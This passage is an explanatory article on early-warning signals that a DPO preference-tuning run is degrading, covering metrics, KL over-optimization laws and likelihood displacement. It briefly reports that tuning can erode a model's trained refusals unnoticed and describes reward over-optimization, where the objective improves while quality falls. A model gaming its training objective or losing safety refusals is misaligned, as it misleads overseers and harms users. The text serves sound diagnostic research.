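# Early-warning signals that a preference-tuning run is degenerating

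## What does a preference-tuning run measure, and what counts as degenerating?

Preference tuning comes late in a language model's training, when the model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. It shifts the model towards answers that people, or another model acting as judge, rate more highly. The offline form uses a fixed set of ranked answers, so the model generates nothing during the run and no separate reward model scores its output. The standard offline method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models tuned with DPO or one of its variants.

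Several of the metrics from a DPO run can improve while the model gets worse. Understanding how this happens requires knowing what each metric measures.

### Probabilities and preference pairs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01.

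Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, so the product of their token probabilities becomes too small to handle. Trainers instead add the natural logarithms of the probabilities: −0.69 − 1.61 − 2.30 = −4.6. The sum is measured in nats. A fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7, and a fall of 2.3 nats divides it by ten. Longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities because the sum has more negative terms.

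Preference tuning usually follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token on a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate good answers to instructions. The preference stage then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a better one (the chosen response) and a worse one (the rejected response). The *DPO Trainer* documentation for Hugging Face's TRL training library gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green".

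In the original recipe, the SFT model writes both answers and people pick the better one. Many later datasets don't use human judges. In one setup, *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) sampled five answers per prompt from the model about to be tuned, scored them with an automatic ranker, and kept the best and the worst. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 instead used responses from other models, taking the chosen ones from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. In that case, the run measures the model's probabilities on text it might never write.

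### The DPO loss

DPO starts from the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model. The goal is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's, and the coefficient beta controls how strongly the training objective penalizes that movement. With a larger beta, the model that maximizes the objective stays closer to the reference.

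This problem has an exact solution. With some algebra, the objective becomes a KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution, plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions match, so the best model is that distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big/\,Z(x).$$

In words, the best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies them up for high-reward answers. $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it runs over every possible answer. Write $\ell^*(y)$ and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the log-probabilities that the best model and the reference model give to answer $y$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

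$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\ell^*(y) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y)\big] + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which puts the probability that a rater picks the chosen response $y_c$ over the rejected response $y_r$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference of the two rewards matters. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the troublesome term cancels. Putting the model in training in place of $\pi^*$ and asking it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible yields the DPO loss for one pair, in which $\ell(y)$ is that model's log-probability for $y$:

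$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell(y_c) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_c)\big] - \beta\,\big[\ell(y_r) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_r)\big]\Big).$$

Each of the two terms that begin with beta is an implicit reward. It equals beta times the difference between the trained model's and the reference model's log-probabilities for the response, or equivalently, beta times the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. The reward margin is the difference between the two implicit rewards. Neither the rewards nor the margin depends on an outside judge. An implicit reward of −1.5 measures how far the model has moved from the reference on one piece of text and does not measure the quality of what the model writes.

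Each training step pushes the chosen log-probability up and the rejected one down, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that already have a wide margin contribute less to the update. But neither the weight nor the loss ever reaches zero. If raters always prefer the same answer, a wider margin always lowers the loss a little further.

Three related methods come up throughout the literature on failing runs.

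- IPO (identity preference optimization) replaces the log-sigmoid with a squared error around a fixed target, so a gap that overshoots the target costs as much as one that falls short.
- SLiC uses a hinge loss, which stops pushing once the gap reaches a set size. The original version, which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, described, compares raw log-probabilities without a reference model and adds an SFT term.
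- SimPO also drops the reference model. It uses the average log-probability per token and asks the chosen response to win by a target margin.

### What the trainer logs

The current TRL documentation lists the quantities the trainer records by default. The table defines the seven that concern the preference pairs and follows one invented pair through a run with beta at 0.1, the library's default. In training logs, each entry is an average over many pairs.

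| Logged quantity | Definition | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-probability | The model's log-probability for the chosen response | −120 | −135 |
| Rejected log-probability | The same for the rejected response | −118 | −160 |
| Chosen reward | Beta × (chosen log-probability − the reference model's) | 0 | −1.5 |
| Rejected reward | The same for the rejected response | 0 | −4.2 |
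| Reward margin | Chosen reward − rejected reward | 0 | 2.7 |
| Preference accuracy | Share of pairs with a positive margin | 0 | 1 |
| Loss | −log σ(margin) | 0.693 | 0.065 |

At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, whatever the data. Later, the log-probability of the chosen response has fallen by 15 nats and that of the rejected response by 42. Multiplying these changes by 0.1 gives rewards of −1.5 and −4.2, a margin of 2.7. The loss has dropped by nine tenths.

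The chosen response, the one the raters preferred, has become $e^{15}$ (about 3.3 million) times less likely, yet by the usual reading this run is a success. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025), a practitioner's guide to such dashboards, advises that the margin should increase and the accuracy should approach 1.0, and both have happened here.

That factor may be less alarming than it sounds. If the response has 100 tokens, a drop of 15 nats is 0.15 nats per token, so a typical token has lost about 14 percent of its probability. We can't tell from the table alone whether such a drop is harmful. The probability of chosen responses commonly falls while the loss improves, which is called likelihood displacement. Hugging Face notes that DPO typically widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses by making the rejected ones less likely, rather than the chosen ones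 more likely.

Preference accuracy counts a pair as correct when its margin is positive, which means that the chosen response has gained on the rejected one since the start of the run. The chosen response may still be the less likely of the two. If the rejected log-probability in the table had fallen only to −134, the margin would be +0.1 and the pair would count as correct, even though the rejected response would still be more probable than the chosen one, at −135. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

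The size of a reward also means little until one divides it by beta. The same 27-nat gap gives a margin of 2.7 at a beta of 0.1 and 13.5 at a beta of 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization in the original DPO experiments. In *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a newcomer asked how to interpret a chosen reward of +15 and a rejected reward of −35. At the default beta of 0.1, those rewards would mean that one log-probability had risen by 150 nats and the other had fallen by 350, both enormous changes.

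Log-probabilities reported by different trainers may also not be comparable. The standard DPO loss sums them over the tokens of a response, but NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.dpo* has a setting to average them instead. The same model may therefore have a log-probability of −1.3 in one log and −135 in another.

TRL also records the gradient norm, the logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities), the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction matches the chosen response, and the entropy of its predictions. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. The trainer computes it over the tokens of the dataset's responses, so it measures the model's uncertainty on existing text rather than on text the model generates.

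Three things remain for the user to add:

- *KL divergence from the reference model.* By definition this is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers that the trained model writes, so measuring it requires generating some.
- *Entropy on the model's own text*, which can differ from entropy on the dataset's responses.
- *Sampled answers to a fixed set of prompts*, for people or programs to read.

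By default, the run also skips evaluation on held-out pairs. A DPO run can therefore finish with every curve looking normal before anyone has read any of the tuned model's output.

The log already contains a partial substitute for the missing KL figure. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the average chosen reward, divided by beta and negated, approximates the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the trained one. The approximation holds when the chosen responses resemble what the reference model would write, as they do after SFT on those responses, but fails when they come from a different and much stronger model.

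### Shifts that leave the loss unchanged

The pair in the table ends at log-probabilities of −135 and −160. Adding 15 to both gives −120 and −145. The chosen response is then exactly as likely as before training, the rewards are 0 and −2.7, and the margin is still 2.7. Subtracting 100 from both instead gives −235 and −260, with rewards of −11.5 and −14.2. The margin is still 2.7 and the loss is still 0.065, but the chosen response is about $10^{50}$ times less likely than before training.

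Loss, margin and accuracy are identical in all three cases because each depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so telling the cases apart requires separate curves for the chosen and rejected responses. The factor that shrinks training updates as the margin grows depends on the same difference, so it does not stop both log-probabilities from falling together.

This freedom is harmless in the theory behind DPO. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model. The probabilities of all possible answers must sum to one, so no model can lower them all at once. But a real dataset contains only two of the vast number of possible answers to a prompt, and the probabilities of both can fall as long as the probability of some answer outside the data rises.

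The later paper on over-optimization gives a minimal example. A prompt has three possible answers. One rater prefers the first answer to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and the third answer never appears in the data. A model that gives the three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 minimizes the DPO loss, but so does one that gives them 0, 0 and 1, which puts all the probability on the unrated answer. The contradictory labels simplify the proof, but the effect does not depend on them. In another experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. All three methods lowered the probability of both sequences, while sequences outside the data gained substantial probability.

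Changing the loss helps less than one might expect. IPO was designed for the case where one-sided preferences let DPO drift ever further from the reference. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that IPO's squared error discourages the ratio between the two responses' probabilities from moving far from the reference model's ratio. But it restrains only that ratio. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO, like DPO, does not keep the probability of each response near its starting value. SimPO's loss also stays the same when both responses' average per-token log-probabilities move by the same amount. The original SLiC-HF is an exception, since its SFT term grows when the model's probability for a target answer falls.

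### Four kinds of damage

"Degenerating" covers several failures, and a metric that catches one may miss the others.

The most obvious form of degeneration is collapse into repetition or noise. The DPO paper shows examples from unlikelihood training, a cruder method that raises the chosen log-probability and lowers the rejected one without DPO's weight, which shrinks as the reward margin grows. Asked to summarize a forum post, the resulting model wrote a word or two and then repeated "when" to the end. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to pushing likelihoods down without limit. Milder repetition is easy to overlook. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation said, in a sentence since removed, that a rising reward margin "indicates that the model is improving". Just below, it showed a tuned 0.5-billion-parameter model giving the same description of the company three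 times in one answer. Hugging Face did not say whether tuning caused the repetition, and a model that small may have repeated itself before tuning.

A diffuse loss of quality is harder to spot. The answers remain fluent and on topic, but a judge comparing them with an earlier checkpoint's answers prefers the earlier ones. This is the usual result of over-optimization, in which the training objective keeps improving while real quality falls. The decline can't be detected from any single answer, only from a win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's answer to another's.

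Length can also drift. Zhao and colleagues saw this early, when they trained a summarization model directly on human preference data. The loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer without stabilizing. They suspected the cause was the training data, which other models had written. The model was still usable. The checkpoint they selected wrote about 41 words per summary, against 24 for the SFT model, and an automatic ranker preferred its summaries to the human-written references 83 percent of the time. Growth in length counts as damage when it adds no content, but a judge that favors long answers may still reward it.

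Finally, a model can lose a capability or a trained behavior. It may get worse at arithmetic, forget facts, or stop refusing dangerous requests. If the preference data contains no arithmetic or dangerous requests, metrics computed on it don't test for losses in those areas. Meng and colleagues, whose method has no explicit penalty for moving away from the starting model, credit a small learning rate and varied preference data with helping to prevent such forgetting. But an engineer can't tell from these set-up choices whether a particular run has gone wrong.

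### What makes a metric an early warning

A useful warning sign appears before the model's answers visibly get worse. Checking this requires both the metric and an independent record of when quality began to fall, taken from the sampled answers or test scores of successive checkpoints. A metric that changes at the same time as the answers can confirm a problem, but it leaves no time to stop the run or keep an earlier checkpoint.

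A warning signal should also rarely fire on healthy runs. Suppose one run in twenty degenerates, and an alarm catches every bad run but also fires on one healthy run in ten. In a hundred runs, it will fire about fifteen times, and roughly two thirds of those alarms will be false. Engineers soon learn to ignore such an alarm. The chosen log-probability is an obvious concern because, although it takes no extra compute to track and moves early, Rafailov and colleagues found that it also falls in runs that are improving.

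The third requirement is that the signal take little computation. The trainer already computes the logged quantities. Scoring a held-out set of texts takes some extra computation, generating answers takes more, and having a strong model judge those answers or running a full set of benchmarks takes still more. An engineer can check logged metrics at every step but can run a benchmark suite at only a few checkpoints, so a signal that takes little computation may be worth having even if it only shows when to run a more demanding test.

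## How far can the model move from its starting point before quality falls?

Experiments show that quality rises and then falls as the model moves away from the reference model. The KL divergence at which quality starts to fall varies with the model, the loss and the amount of data, so an engineer can't use the same limit for every run.

### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence between two models depends on which of them supplies the answers. For a single prompt, with $\ell$ again standing for log-probability,

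$$\text{reverse KL} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\ell(y)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)\big],$$

$$\text{forward KL} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)-\ell(y)\big].$$

Reverse KL, the version in the DPO objective, averages over answers sampled from the model being trained. Forward KL averages over answers sampled from the reference model. The names vary between papers. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) uses "forward" for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is reverse KL as defined here.

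Reverse KL rises more when a model starts to write strange text, and forward KL rises more when it stops writing things it used to write. Suppose the reference model gives a sensible answer a probability of 0.999 and a nonsensical one 0.001. If training moves both to 0.5, reverse KL is 2.76 nats but forward KL is only 0.69, because the reference model almost never produces the nonsense. If the reference model instead splits its probability evenly between two good answers and training raises one of them to 0.99, reverse KL is 0.64 nats and forward KL is 1.61.

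### What the estimates cost

Computing KL exactly would require a sum over every possible answer, so trainers estimate it from samples. For reverse KL, the current model generates answers, then both it and the starting model score them. Kruzhilov used 256 validation prompts with eight answers each, so every measurement required generating 2,048 answers. Generation takes most of the time because a model writes one token at a time but can score a finished answer in a single pass.

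The simplest estimate of the KL is the average of $\ell(y)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the sampled answers. It is right on average but noisy, and it can be negative even though the true KL cannot. In one of Kruzhilov's runs, where the model had barely moved from the reference, the estimate was −0.0033 nats per token after the first epoch (one pass through the data).

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, compared this average with two alternatives. The first, a popular correction by John Schulman, adds $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y) - 1$ to each term, which averages to zero and keeps every term from going negative. However, a single sampled answer that the reference model finds far more likely than the trained model does can dominate the result, and the variance can be unbounded. The second alternative, which Amini and colleagues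 propose, computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled answer, using the whole vocabulary instead of only the sampled token. Both models have already produced those probabilities, so the method needs no extra computation. It is also right on average, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple average. It gave the steadiest estimates of how far a GPT-2 model had moved after fine-tuning towards positive film reviews.

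Forward KL takes less compute to track than reverse KL. The reference model never changes, so an engineer can sample its answers and store their log-probabilities once, before the run. Each later measurement takes only a scoring pass by the model in training. Where the chosen responses resemble the reference model's own writing, the engineer can approximate forward KL from the training log, without another scoring pass, by dividing the chosen reward by beta and negating the result.

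Any KL limit also needs a unit, either nats per answer or nats per token, because logs use both. A KL of 0.5 nats per token amounts to 100 nats over a 200-token answer.

### Quality rises, then falls

The founding study of over-optimization in offline methods is a 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues. They used Pythia, a family of open research models, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries, they trained each model for one epoch on 92,000 pairs of summaries. They tested each of the three sizes with three methods (DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC that uses a reference model) and seven values of beta per method, for a total of 63 configurations.

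To measure quality, they sampled summaries of 256 held-out posts at four checkpoints during training and again at the end. GPT-4 Turbo compared each summary with the dataset's summary of the same post, with the two shown in random order. They used the same 256 prompts to estimate KL.

With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL grew. The runs with small betas, which moved furthest from the starting model, generally reached their highest win rate about a quarter of the way through the epoch. That is roughly 180 updates at the study's batch size of 128, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of them. After the peak, the win rate declined for the rest of the epoch while KL kept climbing.

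KL rose almost continuously before and after the peak, so only its level, not its direction, could serve as a warning.

The KL divergence from the starting model at which quality began to fall depended on the loss and on model size. At the same beta, IPO ended at a lower KL than DPO or SLiC and lost less quality, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL values than the larger models under the same settings, and its quality started to fall almost immediately.

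A win rate from 256 prompts has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and a handful of checkpoints cannot locate a peak precisely, so the evidence for the hump is that it recurs across many configurations. It appeared again when the team trained Gemma2-2b, a small Google model, with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and when they replaced reverse KL with the forward-KL stand-in. It also remained after they corrected for answer length. They did not test models above 6.9 billion parameters.

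### The over-optimization law

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already measured the same rise and fall in reinforcement learning. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, tuned a language model against those, and then scored the results with the large one. With $d$ as the square root of the reverse KL, the gain in true score over the starting model followed

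$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve to data, and $b$ is unrelated to DPO's beta. The curve climbs more steeply when $a$ is larger and starts to decline earlier when $b$ is larger.

Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 win rates in place of the true score and found that the formula also fits offline training, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula, so the data support a rise and then a fall in quality but don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

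To find the peak, set the slope to zero:

$$R'(d) = a - b\log d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\,a/b-1}.$$

The second derivative, $-b/d$, is negative for positive $b$, so the curve has a maximum at $d^*$. With $a=2$ and $b=1$, $d^*$ is $e$, or about 2.72, and the KL at the peak is $e^2$, or about 7.4 nats. The height of the peak is $b\,d^*$. At a distance of $k\,d^*$, the curve's height is $k(1-\log k)$ times the peak height, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$.

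| KL in the example (nats) | Multiple of the KL at the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 3.7 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 7.4 | 1 | 100% |
| 14.8 | 2 | 92% |
| 29.6 | 4 | 61% |
| 54.6 | 7.4 | 0% |

The curve of quality against KL is flat near its peak, so a run that reaches twice the best KL loses little quality. The stopping rule can therefore be imprecise, provided the engineer knows roughly where the peak is.

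Predicting the peak during a run is much harder because the KL at the peak, $e^{2(a/b-1)}$, is very sensitive to the ratio of the two constants. Raising $a/b$ from 2 to 2.5 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats, and lowering it to 1.5 moves the peak to 2.7 nats. A forecast would also have to rely on the first checkpoints, where KL is low, and Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails there because its slope becomes infinite at zero KL.

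### More comparisons allow more movement

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) traces the decline to DPO maximizing its estimate of the reward as if the estimate were exact. If one answer looks slightly better than another but the evidence for it is much weaker, DPO still favors it. The theoretical guarantees for DPO therefore require data that cover everything the model might write. Without that coverage, the tuned model can be much worse than alternatives that the data do cover.

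The proposed remedy is to train several models on separate parts of the data and favor answers to which they all assign high probability. This outperformed DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. On this account, moving away from the starting point lowers quality when it takes the model beyond what the data can support, so a larger dataset should allow the model to move further.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much longer. In their simplified model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, no method can gain more than

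$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of $n$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average, and picking it costs about $\log n$ nats. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, a budget much larger than the logarithm of $M$ brings no further gain and risks over-optimization.

The budget therefore grows slowly with the data, by only 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase. If we ignore $p$, 600 comparisons support about 6.4 nats and 300,000 support about 12.6.

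Aouad and colleagues tested the theory with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons and used them either to pick the best of up to 8,192 sampled answers or to reweight the samples. The highest true gain grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, and for the smallest reward model, trained on noiseless labels, this curve explained 99 percent of the variation. But $\log M$ fitted that model's results almost as well. The fits describe the height of the peak but not the KL at which it occurs, so the rule for setting the budget rests mainly on the theory. The researchers did not train a language model on the comparisons.

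The general direction agrees with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that more comparisons meant less over-optimization, though they could not fit a clean formula for the effect of data size. In their experiments, using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training the reward model for four epochs instead of one changed nothing.

### Beta also changes the step size

In the derivation of DPO, a smaller beta lets the model move further, but during training beta also multiplies every update. Let $\Delta$ be the reward margin divided by beta, measured in nats. The weight on a pair is then $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which starts at $\beta/2$. If beta is tiny, the updates are too, and the run can end before the model has moved much from its starting point.

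Kruzhilov demonstrated this by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from NVIDIA, with the same learning rate in every run. The table gives the reverse KL at the epoch where each run best separated the held-out pairs.

| Beta | Reverse KL (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 |

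A simple model accounts for this shape. Suppose that updates stop mattering once the weight on a pair drops below some small threshold $\tau$. Solving $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=\tau$ gives the gap at which training stalls:

$$\Delta^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\Big).$$

If beta is at or below $2\tau$, the weight is too small from the start and the model barely moves. The gap is widest when beta is about $4.6\tau$ and shrinks beyond that. In these runs, $\tau$ was about 0.0006, so the maximum is at a beta of just under 0.003.

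TRL's default beta of 0.1 is far above that value, in the range where a larger beta keeps the model closer to the reference. Kruzhilov also used plain gradient descent for this sweep. AdamW, the more common optimizer, rescales the updates and hides the effect except at very small betas. So in ordinary practice a larger beta still keeps the model closer to the reference, but the distance also depends on the learning rate.

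Two runs can have nearly the same validation loss even when one has moved much further from the starting model. In a second experiment, Kruzhilov trained the same model on another dataset, UltraFeedback, once with a beta of 0.01 and once with a beta of 0.02 and half the learning rate. A gap of 100 nats at the smaller beta gives the same DPO loss as a gap of 50 nats at the larger one. From the first epoch on, the two validation losses differed by at most 0.005, but after six epochs the KL was 0.81 nats per token in the run with the smaller beta and 0.28 in the other.

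The run that had moved further also produced worse answers. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, it won 49 percent of comparisons after a correction for answer length, while the other run won 62 percent. An engineer could not have distinguished the two runs by their loss, but could have by their KL divergence from the starting model. On HelpSteer3, a similar pair of runs differed in KL by a factor of ten.

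### A fixed KL limit as an alarm

No single KL value works as an alarm for all models and losses. In the Pythia experiments, the safe distance changed with model size and with the loss, even though the data and the judge stayed the same. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning took far more KL to improve the model, and to over-optimize it, than picking the best of several samples did.

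Distance limits derived from sample selection transfer poorly to DPO. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 training pairs, and the natural logarithm of that number is 11 nats. But the better of Kruzhilov's two runs ended at 0.28 nats per token, or 56 nats over a 200-token answer.

When Gao and colleagues tuned language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, quality peaked at almost the same KL. This seems to conflict with the early decline of the smallest Pythia model. A likely explanation is that Gao and colleagues could enlarge the language model without changing the reward model. In DPO, one network serves as both, so a smaller model also has a cruder estimate of the reward.

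The case for a KL limit is much stronger within one training recipe. Gao and colleagues found that the true score depended only on the KL the model had reached, no matter how strongly they penalized KL during training. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although they caution that this may depend on their settings. A team that repeatedly tunes similar models with the same loss and similar data can therefore use the KL at which quality peaked in a pilot run as a reference point. If the fitted law holds, an alarm set at twice that KL will go off when the model has lost about 8 percent of its peak gain.

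An alarm set at a KL limit catches only damage that comes with distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small but well-targeted change can alter a model's behavior substantially at a low KL. A model that stays under the limit may therefore still have lost a specific skill or a trained refusal.

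## Is a falling chosen log-probability a warning?

When the chosen log-probability falls, probability has moved to other text. This is harmful only if that text is worse than the chosen response, and the training log doesn't record where the probability went.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named and formally defined likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses are lower at the end of training than at the start. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, as when a model shifts from "Yes" to "yes", and catastrophic if they are much worse, as when a model shifts from "No" to "Yes" and reverses its answer.

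### One prompt, one token

Researchers had previously attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses, large datasets or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues tested whether any of these was necessary by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement. They gave three open models, with 1, 2 and 8 billion parameters, a brief round of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, then ran 100 steps of DPO on one of those prompts at a beta of 0.1. They repeated this with ten different prompts for each pair of answer tokens and excluded any run in which the loss rose, so unstable optimization can't explain the results.

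| Model | Training pair | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Other spellings of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

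The largest fall in the table was harmless. "Yes" lost nearly all its probability in Llama-3-8B, but that probability went to variants such as "yes" in lower case or with a space in front. "Sure" lost much less, but some of its probability went to "No" and "Never". Ranking these runs by the size of the fall would therefore have made the harmless one look the most serious.

The table gives the largest drop between any two steps of a run, which can differ greatly from the change over the whole run. The harmful shifts were also brief in OLMo-1B and Gemma-2B. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" rose within five steps in all eight stable runs, by 0.40 on average. By step 25, "no" with a leading space had gained 0.90 and "Yes" was no longer among the biggest gainers. In Gemma-2B, "yes" or "Yeah" was among the top three gainers in only a few runs, and only early on. In Llama-3-8B, however, "Sure" finished 0.86 above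 where it started.

These recoveries are weak reassurance for an ordinary run, which trains on each pair once per epoch instead of 100 times in a row and may never reverse an early shift. In a larger experiment by the same group, models trained on refusals refused unsafe requests less often after training than before.

### How the preferred token loses probability

To predict the next token, a model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each token in the vocabulary has an output vector of the same length. The model computes a token's score by multiplying the hidden state and the token's output vector entry by entry and summing the results. The token's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the tokens' scores.

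Take a vocabulary of three tokens, with output vectors No (2, 0), Never (2, 1) and Yes (0, −2), and a hidden state of (1, 0). The scores are 2, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Now train the model to prefer "No" over "Never", changing only the hidden state $h$. The normalizing sum cancels in the difference between the two log-probabilities, so

$$\log p(\text{No}) - \log p(\text{Never}) = h\cdot(W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}) = h\cdot(0,-1),$$

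where $W$ stands for a token's output vector. The quickest way to widen the gap is to move the hidden state in the direction (0, −1).

| Hidden state | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | Gap between "No" and "Never" (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0 |
| (1, −0.44) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| (1, −1) | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 1 |
| (1, −2) | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 2 |

The score of "No" stays at 2. Its probability rises at first because "Never" is losing, then falls because "Yes" is gaining faster than "Never" loses. By the time the hidden state reaches (1, −1), the gap has grown by one nat, as the loss requires, but "No" has fallen from 0.47 to 0.42 and "Yes" has risen from 0.06 to 0.42. The preferred token in Llama-3-8B, "Yes", also rose and then fell. It gained 0.53 in the first five steps, then collapsed as its other spellings gained probability.

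"No" and "Never" have similar vectors because they mean similar things. Subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, including the part that separates both from "Yes". Training then moves the hidden state along the remaining difference. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a single one-token pair, the more closely another token's vector aligns with this difference, the more log-probability that token gains. In all the models and pairs they measured, the larger component of the difference vector was orthogonal to the preferred token's vector.

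A real model also trains its output vectors. The same paper proves that if training changed only those vectors and left the hidden state fixed, the preferred token in a single one-token pair could never lose probability. The fall therefore requires the hidden state to change. With longer responses, the overlap between the hidden states of the two responses also matters, and the CHES score measures this overlap before training starts.

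### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived a condition that covers responses of any length. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the chosen log-probability, meaning the direction in which a change to the model's parameters raises it fastest, and let $g_r$ be the same for the rejected response. One small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by about

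$$\Delta\ell(y_c) \approx C\,\big(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c\cdot g_r\big), \qquad \Delta\ell(y_r) \approx C\,\big(g_c\cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2\big),$$

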